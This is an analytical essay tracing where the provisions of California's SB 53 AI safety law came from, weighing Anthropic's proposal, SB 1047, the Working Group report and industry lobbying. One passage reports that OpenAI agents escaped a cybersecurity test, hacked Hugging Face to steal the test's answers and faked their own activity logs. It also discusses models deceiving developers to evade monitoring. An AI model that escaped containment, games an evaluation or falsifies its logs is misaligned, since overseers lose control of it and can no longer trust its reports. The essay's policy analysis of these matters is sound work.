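SB 53 excludes some further risks, and Anthropic's proposal has no similar exclusions. The law does not count information from a model that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, or a fall in share value. The committee traced the general approach to the Working Group report, which advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that AI models add to what search engines and other existing technology already make possible.

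The inclusion of cyberattacks is also evidence against the proposal being SB 53's source. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most developers' frameworks focus on weapons of the four types above, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. SB 53 includes all of these. Anthropic's text has no separate category for cyberattacks, so on this point the statute is closer to general industry practice than to the proposal.

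### What California added

The largest addition in SB 53 is incident reporting. Developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. Members of the public can report incidents too, and the office must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027. The office may accept a federal reporting system in place of California's if the federal system is at least as strict.

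An incident has to fit one of four descriptions. The first three require harm: death or injury from unauthorised access to model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It requires no injury, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

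A difficult case for these definitions arose in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without supervision, had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to steal the test's answers. The local news site Mission Local reported that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public broadcaster KQED described the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

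SB 53 leaves unclear whether OpenAI had to report what happened in its test. The law's exclusion for tests applies only to its fourth description of a reportable incident, and only to tests meant to draw out deception. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, and outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Someone could argue that this was reportable deception, but they would still have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Anthropic's proposal would not have required a report, because it contained no incident reporting.

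SB 53 also requires companies to report on models before releasing them to the public. Anthropic's proposal would have made companies publish the framework they used to develop models, but report on a particular model only when they released it. Under SB 53, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential, so the public cannot tell how thorough they are.

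Anthropic's proposal would have required a company to describe its processes for raising concerns and its protections against retaliation, while SB 53 creates whistleblower rights that employees can enforce in court. The employee must first show that a protected disclosure probably contributed to the employer's action, such as a dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Courts can award legal fees to employees who win. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who reports a concern monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

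These rights belong only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* objects that this leaves out thousands of junior staff, as well as freelancers, temporary workers and outside partners. Those who are employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but they have less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

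Anthropic later described its proposal in terms closer to SB 53. In December 2025 it summarised the proposal as a framework for federal legislation that would make it illegal to punish employees who raise concerns about violations. The July text was not specifically federal, and it required only that a company's framework describe protections from retaliation. On whistleblowers, SB 53 therefore matches the December summary more closely than it matches the July text, which was the version that existed while the legislature was considering the bill.

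CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing cluster for research, has even less to do with Anthropic's proposal. Wiener had already included it in SB 1047. SB 53 sets up a fourteen-member consortium of academics, labour representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts to design the cluster, but only if the legislature provides the money.

### Distinctive and generic wording

Anthropic could score well on a measure of preference attainment. SB 53 includes, in some form, seven of ten requests in the company's proposal: limits on coverage, the framework, the system card, justified redactions, five-year retention, the ban on false statements and penalties sought by the attorney general. It omits the cure period, the named officer and certification.

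Most of the seven similarities are poor evidence of borrowing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published safety frameworks, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. System cards were also common. Almost any statute that makes companies publish technical documents would give enforcement to the attorney general and protect trade secrets. Exempting small companies was an obvious response to the complaints about SB 1047.

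Both documents pair a duty to justify redactions with a five-year retention period. This looks like stronger evidence of influence, but the five years apply to different records, and SB 1047 had already used a five-year period in 2024. The ban on false statements about a company's own framework is probably the most distinctive match in substance, but the two texts differ on intent, good faith and the subjects they cover. A legislature that makes companies publish safety claims also has an obvious reason of its own to ban false ones.

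The missing clauses count slightly against direct copying. Under the invented figures used earlier for a distinctive clause, one missing clause would lower a 50 percent chance of borrowing to 39 percent, and three independent ones would lower it to 20 percent. Those figures probably overstate the effect here, because the right to cure and certification are familiar legal devices, and drafters who had read the proposal could have rejected either on its merits. The absence of the named officer is better evidence because that clause matches Anthropic's own internal arrangements.

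The dates don't settle whether Anthropic's proposal shaped SB 53 either. The committee's July analysis covered the bill as amended on 8 July, one day after Anthropic published. Drafters could hardly have based that version on the public document, though they could have seen a draft privately. They then had two months to use the proposal before the amendments of 5 September. The committee named SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the Working Group report as inspirations for the bill, and did not mention Anthropic's proposal. The text of the statute gives no strong reason to doubt that list, although a legislative committee might prefer not to credit a company.

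### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after those amendments. It credited the Working Group with the principle of "trust but verify" and Wiener with putting that principle into a bill. It did not mention its July proposal or claim to have contributed any text. This does not rule out a role in the drafting, because the company has reason to be modest about one: a law looks less impressive if a company it regulates appears to have written it.

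Anthropic claimed that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports a similar comment from the company, that this was something it "actually already does". Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as codifying voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. This account suited both Anthropic and Wiener because it made the bill sound modest. It also matches the legislature's findings.

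Anthropic was open about how the law would help it compete. It warned that without one, developers would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and it wanted its competitors to follow the same rules. Rivals that had done less testing would face larger new costs, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to support SB 53 whether or not it had influenced the bill's text.

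The company also listed changes it still wanted. It accepted the 10^26 threshold as a starting point but worried that this might miss some powerful models. It thought developers should have to give more detail about their tests and mitigations, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. It did not ask for the cure period, the officer or certification, perhaps because these had never mattered much to Anthropic, or perhaps because it thought the bill was too far along to reopen them. Either way, the endorsement shows that the company could accept the bill without them, but it does not show that legislators had made concessions to win its support.

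Anthropic (2026) made a larger claim when it announced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It wrote that the principles behind voluntary standards, including its own, had "helped to inform" early AI policy, and gave SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code as examples. GovAI goes further and describes companies' frameworks as a foundation for these laws. Both claims are about the frameworks that companies adopted from 2023 onwards, and neither depends on the July 2025 proposal. That makes them easier to believe, but it also spreads the credit across several companies.

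### The compliance framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage or loss of control by AI systems. It sorts models into tiers of capability and explains how the company mitigates risks, protects model weights and responds to incidents. The current version also covers harmful manipulation, which is outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk but within the EU code. Anthropic also uses the framework to meet other regulatory requirements.

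Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, separate from its SB 53 compliance framework. SB 53's penalty for breaking promises applies to the developer's "own frontier AI framework". If that means only the compliance framework, Anthropic can break or weaken a promise in the voluntary policy without risking that penalty. It still could not mislead the public, because the law's ban on false statements covers everything the company claims about managing catastrophic risk.

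Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy two months later. Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Anthropic moved some commitments on security audits into the compliance framework, where the state may be better able to enforce them. The law has therefore given the company a reason to decide which promises to put in the document that California can enforce, rather than simply making its existing safety policy legally binding.

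Anthropic's compliance framework also takes text from the law. Zhu found that its section on revisions follows SB 53 almost word for word and then adds a changelog. A researcher who ran text-matching software on the two documents without checking their dates might wrongly conclude that California had copied Anthropic. The framework reached its fourth version on 24 July 2026, and by the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the portal that hosts the framework.

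## Who wrote SB 53's provisions first

Most of SB 53's provisions predate the proposal Anthropic published on 7 July 2025. Some come from SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, and others from the Working Group report, and both drew on documents that AI companies were already publishing. However, a few provisions entered the bill in the nine days after Anthropic's proposal, and these are the most likely to have been borrowed directly from it.

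| Provision | Earliest likely source | When it entered SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | SB 1047, 2024 | Early 2025 |
| CalCompute | SB 1047, 2024 | Early 2025 |
| Published safety framework | Company policies, 2023; SB 1047 as a legal duty | 8 July 2025 |
| Report on each new model | Company system cards | 8 July |
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | President Biden's executive order on AI, October 2023 | 8 July |
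| Incident reports from developers | SB 1047, 2024 | 8 July |
| Incident reports from the public | Working Group report, 2025 | 8 July |
| Risks from internal use | Working Group report, 2025 | 8 July |
| Justified redactions | Unclear; Anthropic published a similar clause on 7 July | 8 July |
| Disclosure of capability thresholds | Company policies, 2023 | 16 July |
| Revenue test for large developers | Anthropic's proposal, 7 July 2025 | 16 July |
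| Ban on false statements about following the framework | Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, July 2024 | 16 July |
| 24-hour warning of imminent danger | Assembly committee, after comparison with New York's bill | 16 July |

### SB 1047 and Anthropic's letter of 2024

Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice in 2023, and in February 2024 Wiener's SB 1047 proposed making them compulsory. The bill called the document a "safety and security protocol" and defined it as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing a model's risks. SB 53's text of 8 July 2025 used the same name and the same phrase to define it. Legislators changed the name to "frontier AI framework" that September but kept the defining phrase, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the new version shows. Neither version of SB 53 used Anthropic's name for the document, "Secure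 Development Framework". The wording suggests that this central provision came from Wiener's earlier bill.

But Anthropic had influenced that bill too. In a letter of 23 July 2024, the company offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. Its main objection was that the state could punish developers before any harm had occurred. Anthropic wanted to limit such enforcement to cases where a developer failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, where it made materially false statements about its protocol, or where a catastrophic risk was imminent. Under its proposal, if a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The company also asked legislators to drop plans for a regulator called the Frontier Model Division and a rule requiring operators of computing clusters to identify their customers.

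Legislators amended the bill in August. They removed the Frontier Model Division, limited the largest penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, and told courts to consider the quality of a developer's protocol. They kept the customer checks and a Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations. Wiener said the changes addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

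This is better evidence of influence than any similarity between SB 53 and Anthropic's 2025 proposal. The company made specific requests, legislators granted several of them within weeks, and the bill's author linked the changes to the company's concerns. Other companies and academics had asked for some of the same things, so the changes cannot all be credited to Anthropic. Because of the veto, none of these amendments became law.

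Without its references to catastrophes and imminent risks, the letter describes a law that requires a developer to publish a protocol of its own design, follow it and tell the truth about it. SB 53's main duties are similar. Wiener may have had the letter in mind when he started again in 2025, but he could also have reached a similar design by removing from SB 1047 what Newsom and the industry had objected to most.

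### What the Working Group supplied

The first version of SB 53 covered much less than the enacted law. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes it as largely a whistleblower bill, and reports that some safety advocates were disappointed that it had no reporting or auditing requirements. The bill also contained the plan for CalCompute. The Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, before Wiener added the duty to publish a safety framework.

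When Wiener introduced the bill, he said he was "closely monitoring" the Working Group's work, as Lima-Strong reports. The group released a draft report on 18 March. The California Governor's Office, in *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), called it a report on "workable guardrails". The final report of 17 June incorporated public comments on the draft, according to the Governor's Office.

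Anthropic was one of the commenters. The week the draft came out, it praised the draft's emphasis on transparency and wrote that many of the recommendations already reflected industry best practices that the company followed. It pointed out that no law required frontier companies to have a safety policy, describe it publicly or document their tests, "and therefore not all companies do". It thought governments could fix this with a light touch, and promised the Working Group more feedback.

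Anthropic had therefore publicly made the central request of its July proposal by March, more than three months before legislators added such a duty to SB 53. Its observation about uneven practice also resembles a finding in the enacted law. But Anthropic was responding to a draft that already favoured transparency, so these comments cannot have given the Working Group the idea.

In *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) also sent the group their research on liability and insurance. The draft's reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, and Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI the previous autumn.

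SB 53's text shows that its drafters worked closely from the final report. In the July version's findings, they thank the Working Group for "sound principles", and at least five findings repeat those principles almost word for word. One example is "Greater transparency, given current information deficits, can advance accountability, competition, and public trust." The Working Group had also named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments for increasing transparency. The corresponding finding omits third-party evaluations, which the bill did not require.

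SB 53's operative clauses also reflect the report. The Working Group warned that capable AI systems might deceive people by "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and SB 53 uses the same phrase for a risk that developers must address when they use models internally. The group recommended requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to do so, and SB 53 requires reports from developers and accepts them from the public. The group also proposed judging any threshold by how early a developer could tell that it was covered, how easily the threshold could be measured and whether outsiders could verify the result. The July text required the attorney general to consider all three when updating the law's coverage.

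The Working Group's case for disclosure drew on the history of tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about lung cancer, and of energy companies whose internal research predicted environmental harm. The case did not depend on what AI companies wanted, and Anthropic and the Working Group could both support transparency for quite different reasons.

However, the report proposed neither the 15-day deadline nor the $1 billion damage test, so somebody else had to choose them. The July bill set the casualty test at 100 people, and legislators cut it to 50 the following week. The committee's analysis explains the general purpose of these tests but not who suggested the numbers.

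### The one-day gap

Wiener's amendments entered the Assembly's record on 8 July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, a day after Anthropic published its proposal. They turned a short whistleblower bill into a detailed one on disclosure, so someone must have settled most of the wording before the proposal was public.

The contents of the 8 July text of SB 53 also suggest that its drafters did not work from Anthropic's proposal. The text lacked a revenue test, a right to cure and any mention of the safety protocol in its ban on false statements, all of which Anthropic had proposed in some form. It included incident reporting and a duty to publish assessments of risks from internal use, neither of which Anthropic had proposed.

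Anthropic proposed that companies justify their redactions "in the public version", and the SB 53 text of 8 July, the next day, required the same "in any published version". The five-year retention period that accompanies this clause could have come from SB 1047, but the duty to justify redactions could not. Anyone worried that companies will black out too much might propose such a rule, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Even so, private contact would explain more about this provision than about any other in that text.

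If the two were in contact, Anthropic might have shown Wiener's office its proposal in June, or Wiener's office might have shown Anthropic the amendments. A company that knew a bill was coming would have a good reason to publish its own version a day earlier. There is general evidence that companies took part. Adam Billen of Encode told legislators at a hearing, which CalMatters transcribed, that the final bill had grown out of "countless hours" of feedback from experts, industry and academics. He did not say which companies had commented, when, or what they had asked for.

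Private drafts and e-mails could show who wrote SB 53's provisions first, as they did for Amazon in a similar case in Washington State. But California's Legislative Open Records Act lets the legislature withhold preliminary drafts and most correspondence with its members, so researchers may never get that evidence.

Shared sources explain most of the similarity more simply than private contact does. Both texts appeared three weeks after the Working Group's final report, which recommended disclosure of safety practices and test results. Years of company frameworks and system cards were also available as models. There may have been private contact as well, but it isn't needed to explain the main provisions of the 8 July text.

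### The committee's amendments of 16 July

Anthropic published its proposal early enough that drafters could have used it in the next round of amendments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 16 July, and Wiener agreed to a long list of changes, three of which resemble items in the proposal.

The first was a revenue test. SB 53 had previously defined a large developer by computing power alone. The amendment added annual revenue above $100 million, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as a threshold "recently referenced by Anthropic", citing the company's post of 7 July in a footnote. The committee had not included the proposal when it named the bill's general inspirations.

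SB 53 followed Anthropic's suggestion on this test, and the Working Group is an unlikely source for it. The committee presented the test partly as a response to the group's doubts about relying on computing power. But the group had also warned against "customary developer-level metrics" such as a company's size, because small firms can build risky models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups quoted that warning to legislators in September.

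Legislators later raised Anthropic's figure to $500 million but kept a revenue test. The test did not exempt Anthropic, whose revenue was already well above $100 million. It benefited smaller developers, including potential competitors. The committee said the test was meant to spare start-ups. Legislators might well have wanted to do that without prompting, but they would have needed some cutoff, and Anthropic had just published one.

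The second change extended the ban on false statements to statements about a developer's "implementation of or compliance with" its safety protocol. The 8 July text had covered statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer managed it. Nine days before the amendment, Anthropic had asked for a ban on false statements about compliance. In its 2024 letter, it had asked for penalties for false statements about protocols. The enacted law still contains the amendment's language for large developers.

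The committee did not credit Anthropic with the wording, and the idea could plausibly have come from the Working Group instead. The Working Group had pointed out the same gap in whistleblower law that Anthropic wanted its ban to close, and that reasoning leads naturally to a rule against lying about compliance. The existing ban might also have covered many of the same lies, since following a safety protocol is part of managing risk. The timing is consistent with direct borrowing from Anthropic, but the evidence is weaker than for the revenue test.

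The third change gave developers a 30-day right to cure a first violation in the least serious category. Anthropic had asked for 30 days. Trade groups were also lobbying for a cure period, though in September they wanted at least 60 days. Thirty days is a common cure period in consumer law. Legislators removed the clause before passage, so it does not count as something companies obtained from the final law.

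Other amendments adopted that day had different origins. The rule on capability thresholds is the clearest case of company practice reaching the statute through an intermediary. Google had written in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had written in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that the models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. The Working Group quoted both passages in its report, and the committee quoted them from there. The committee observed that developers everywhere used such thresholds and had Wiener amend the bill to require companies to disclose theirs. There is no sign that Google or OpenAI asked for the rule.

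The 24-hour warning came from the committee's comparison of SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline with the 72 hours in New York's RAISE Act. The committee asked whether 15 days was fast enough, and whether the attorney general could respond to something like a newly built bioweapon. Its answer was to keep the 15-day deadline for ordinary reports and add the separate urgent warning.

### Who claims the credit

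The legislature's records give the sponsors the strongest formal claim. The Senate's floor analysis of September 2025 lists the three sponsors under "source", the heading for the organisations behind a bill. Economic Security California Action's statement on the signing, *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), describes the law as the result of a multi-year campaign led by Wiener and the three sponsors.

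None of these organisations has claimed particular clauses as its own, and they credited the Working Group with the ideas. Encode AI (2025) announced on 9 July that the amendments would codify the Working Group's recommendations. In a letter to the committee, the Secure AI Project and its allies matched individual provisions to passages in the Working Group's report. They also said that some required parts of the safety protocol mirrored Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics created in 2023 to score AI companies on how much they disclosed.

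In his statement to the committee, Senator Scott Wiener also credited the Working Group, saying that SB 53 drew on its recommendations. His office later said that the bill enacted them. The Senate's September analysis reprinted the committee statement without updating it, including his praise for an attorney general power that legislators had since removed. The statement therefore describes the July bill and is weak evidence of who shaped the final one.

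Everyone involved had a political reason to mention the report. Newsom would find a second veto harder to justify if the new bill came from his own advisers. The sponsors acknowledged that the Working Group had endorsed no specific legislation, but still called its report the foundation for SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies, who opposed the bill, told the committee in July that SB 53 diverged from the group's findings, and offered amendments they said would bring it closer.

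The copied findings and phrases show that the credit had a real basis, but not who turned the report into statutory language. Wiener's staff, the sponsors and the state's legislative lawyers probably all worked on the 8 July draft, as is usual for sponsored bills in California. The committee staff's role is the best documented, because their analysis gives reasons for each major change of 16 July.

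### Cuéllar's later move to Anthropic

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the Working Group with Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes. He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of California's Supreme Court. On 21 January 2026, seven months after the final report and less than four months after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic (2026) announced that he had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust selects members of the company's board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. On 4 August 2026 Anthropic made him its first chief global affairs officer, as Dastin (2026) reports in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. The job covers policy and relations with governments, and Anthropic mentioned his work on the Working Group when it announced the appointment.

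A critic could reasonably worry about this sequence, because people who write policy may be lenient toward companies they hope to work for, even without any promise of a job. Anthropic also gained someone who knew the thinking behind California's law and the people who made it.

However, both appointments came after the law, so they cannot have influenced it. The prospect of a job could have, but there is no public evidence of earlier discussions with Anthropic or of Cuéllar pushing the report toward the company's position. The report's contents also count somewhat against the suspicion. The Working Group argued that developers alone could not fully understand the risks of their technology and called third-party assessment essential, but Anthropic's July proposal did not require any. The group was also cautious about revenue tests, while Anthropic suggested a revenue threshold.

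Cuéllar was only one of the group's leaders, and not all of them had supported AI safety bills. MultiState notes that Li had lobbied against SB 1047. Cuéllar's move is good evidence of close ties between Anthropic and the people who advise governments on AI, but it is weak evidence about who wrote SB 53.

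## What changed in SB 53 during its passage

SB 53 was at its strictest for about six weeks in the summer of 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had Wiener toughen the bill on 16 July, and legislators then weakened it twice before passing it in September. The committee's analysis of 11 September lists thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but the committee did not say which opponent raised which concern. A later analysis for the Assembly floor reprints the list as "recent amendments" and leaves out the reason.

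### The versions of the bill

The dates below come mainly from two legislative trackers, PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025) and LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Step | State of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Wiener introduces it | A placeholder stating an intent to legislate on frontier models |
| 27 February | First amendments | Mainly whistleblower rules and CalCompute |
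| 28 May | Senate passes it, 37 to 0 | Much the same |
| 8 July | Wiener's amendments | Disclosure rules; coverage by computing power alone; amount of fines left blank |
| 16 July, in print on 17 July | Privacy committee's amendments | $100 million revenue test; audits from 2030; fines of up to $10 million |
| 29 August, in print on 2 September | Appropriations committee's amendments | No audits; $500 million revenue test |
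| 5 September | Floor amendments | Most of the other concessions |
| 13 September | Senate gives final approval, 29 to 8 | Final text |
| 29 September | Newsom signs it | Law |

The evidence for the August step is *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a blog post by nomadsvagabonds that reported both changes within days. The floor analysis of the 2 September text also has the $500 million figure and no audit duty. It still mentions protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope, so legislators probably removed those on 5 September. The analysis is not fully reliable, because it also describes a duty on computing clusters that was in SB 1047, not SB 53.

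How much the opponents won depends on which version of the bill is the baseline. Legislators dropped the audits and the $10 million fine less than two months after adding them. The industry obtained two large concessions compared with the 17 July text, which included both provisions, but avoided two new burdens compared with the 8 July text, which had neither.

### Matching the changes to letters

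The committee quoted at length from two letters opposing the 8 July text. One came from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, and the other, dated 12 July, from a coalition of the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and technology trade groups. CalChamber wrote again in September with TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. OpenAI wrote separately to Newsom in August.

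| Change | Matching request in these letters |
|---|---|
| Audits from 2030 removed | None found |
| Revenue threshold raised from $100 million to $500 million | None for the figure; OpenAI wanted smaller developers exempted |
| Attorney general's power to adjust scope struck | CalChamber coalition, July |
| Incident definitions narrowed to actual harm | Only a general complaint about vague triggers, from the CalChamber coalition |
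| Maximum penalty cut from $10 million to $1 million | None for the amount |
| Contractors dropped from whistleblower protection | CalChamber coalition, July |
| Internal-use assessments made confidential | Only general objections to publishing detail, from both July letters |
| Local rules preempted | None found |

The clearest match between the coalition's requests and the enacted law concerns the attorney general's power. The July text would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation. The coalition objected to giving anyone outside the legislature "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who had to obey the law, and suggested an annual review by a legislative committee. Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations and the legislature decides. This change could matter a great deal because the committee expected training to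 become more efficient, so a developer might build a dangerous model with less computing power than the law's threshold. California would then need a new statute to cover it.

Legislators gave the coalition more than it had asked for on contractors. The July bill counted contractors as employees, which the coalition feared would later cause confusion about who was an employee. It suggested a new term, "covered person", that would protect both employees and contractors. Legislators instead wrote "covered employee" and left contractors out. The committee pointed out that the bill's protections therefore do not cover external auditors or red-teamers (specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses).

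The letters explain the change to incident reporting much less well. The July text required developers to report any theft of model weights, the first time a model crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds, and any loss of control that damaged property. The final text drops the threshold report and requires the other two only if the incident causes death or bodily injury. It also requires developers to report a model that deceives them only if the deception involves increased catastrophic risk. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model today and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to tell California.

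Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* that a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. The coalition mainly objected to making developers report incidents in products that other companies had built on their models. It also asked legislators to remove vague triggers, but the theft of weights is a clear one.

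Neither July letter mentioned assessments of internal use, but the coalition objected to publishing detailed security practices, which it compared to a bank posting a map of its cameras online. Legislators replaced publication with confidential summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services. In September, the coalition objected to sending the summaries every three months.

Some of the best evidence for the trade groups' influence is in less prominent changes. The coalition had complained that "catastrophic risk", "dangerous capability" and "critical safety incident" overlapped, and legislators merged the second term into the first. The coalition also wanted the definition of catastrophic risk to exclude publicly available information, harm to which a model did not materially contribute, and federal operations, and the final law excludes all three. SB 1047 had already excluded the first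 two, so only the federal exemption looks like distinctive evidence of influence. The coalition failed to get blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats excluded, but the final law covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. The July text had also covered merely assisting in one.

The coalition also asked to replace the new transparency report with existing model cards that would include a high-level summary of the tests and any outside assessment. The July text had no clause accepting such cards. The final law has one, and the law requires large developers to provide summaries and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Anthropic had proposed something similar five days before the coalition's letter, so at least two industry parties had advocated this feature. In September the coalition thanked Wiener for reducing the required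 detail.

### What the penalty cut did

The committee described the change in fines as a cut from $10 million to $1 million. This is true of the highest fine, but the July text had a separate maximum for each level of seriousness. In the table, "danger" means a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

| Violation | Maximum in July | Maximum in the law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no danger | $10,000, with 30 days to cure a first violation | $1 million |
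| Knowing but no danger, or unknowing with danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with danger, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with danger, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The lower maximum fine helped only companies that repeatedly and knowingly created danger. The maximum for filing a document late rose a hundredfold, to $1 million, although the law ties the amount to the severity of the violation, so a court should not impose anything close to that for a late document. In September the coalition complained about a $1 million fine for a "possible paperwork error". It had asked for at least 60 days to cure violations, but the final text removed even the 30 days allowed in the July text.

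The law is still lenient toward the worst conduct. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. San Francisco Public Press calculated that, for an event that kills 50 people, this comes to $20,000 per life. That figure is a little misleading, because the fine punishes a company for breaking the disclosure rules or its own framework rather than for the deaths.

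### The audits and the revenue threshold

The removed audit clause would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the company had substantially followed its safety protocol, identified any parts of the protocol too unclear to check, and sent the attorney general a short summary. Without the clause, SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to look for commitments too vague to be broken.

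The committee had defended audits by arguing that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams. It knew from comments to the Working Group that few qualified AI auditors existed, so it chose 2030 as the start date to give the market time to grow.

No published letter explains why legislators removed the audit clause. Both July letters predate the removal, and by September the coalition had no reason to mention it. The Assembly Appropriations Committee removed the clause while SB 53 was in its "suspense file" with some 260 other bills. According to San Francisco Public Press, the committee decides in secret which of those bills may go forward. Its job is to consider what bills cost the state, but cost is a weak explanation here. Although the state's Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year for its duties under the bill, most of that was for handling reports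 and enforcement, and developers would have hired the auditors themselves. Illinois later adopted an audit requirement that starts two years earlier than California's would have.

The origin of the revenue threshold is better documented. When the privacy committee added the test on 16 July, it cited Anthropic for the $100 million figure. The Chamber of Progress had attacked a different test with the same figure, a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold" based on the cost of training a model. SB 1047 had a test of that kind, but SB 53's July text did not.

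None of the letters asked for a $500 million revenue threshold. The CalChamber coalition opposed any test of company size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers can build powerful models. The increase directly benefited frontier developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, but it did not exempt the best-known developers. San Francisco Public Press named five companies that the law's main duties would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

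The bill became stricter for the smallest frontier developers. Under the July text, a company below the revenue threshold had no disclosure duties, however powerful its model. The final text requires such a company to publish a short transparency report and to report incidents. Adam Billen of Encode described these duties as an addition when he testified on 11 September, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

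### The private negotiations

Several of the most important changes have no matching letter, so they probably came from private talks. Wiener told the September hearing that he had worked intensively with stakeholders, "including the administration". Billen said that the last round of amendments came from negotiations with both stakeholders and the administration. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part. He said that Anthropic had provided technical assistance and that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet.

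This is the most direct public evidence that Anthropic helped with the bill beyond publishing its proposal. On the day Newsom signed it, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was proud to have worked with Wiener to "bring industry to the table" and develop practical safeguards, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Neither statement identifies which clauses Anthropic helped with. "Technical assistance" could mean checking a definition of computing power or drafting the incident rules. When San Francisco Public Press asked who had made individual edits, Wiener's staff said they could not answer.

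The governor's office had the strongest bargaining position. Newsom had vetoed one bill by Wiener and could veto another, and Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation". Newsom may have wanted a lighter bill for his own reasons, or his staff may have passed on what companies told them, and either would produce the same amendments. So if an amendment matches a trade group's letter, the group got what it asked for, but not necessarily because of the letter.

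### OpenAI's request to the governor

One company's request is public in full. On 11 August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom about state rules for frontier models. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked California to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they had either signed a parallel framework, such as the EU code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The letter does not name SB 53, but the request would have covered it.

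OpenAI was already on course to qualify by both routes. It had announced the previous week that it intended to sign the EU code, and it had committed to testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates models for national security risks.

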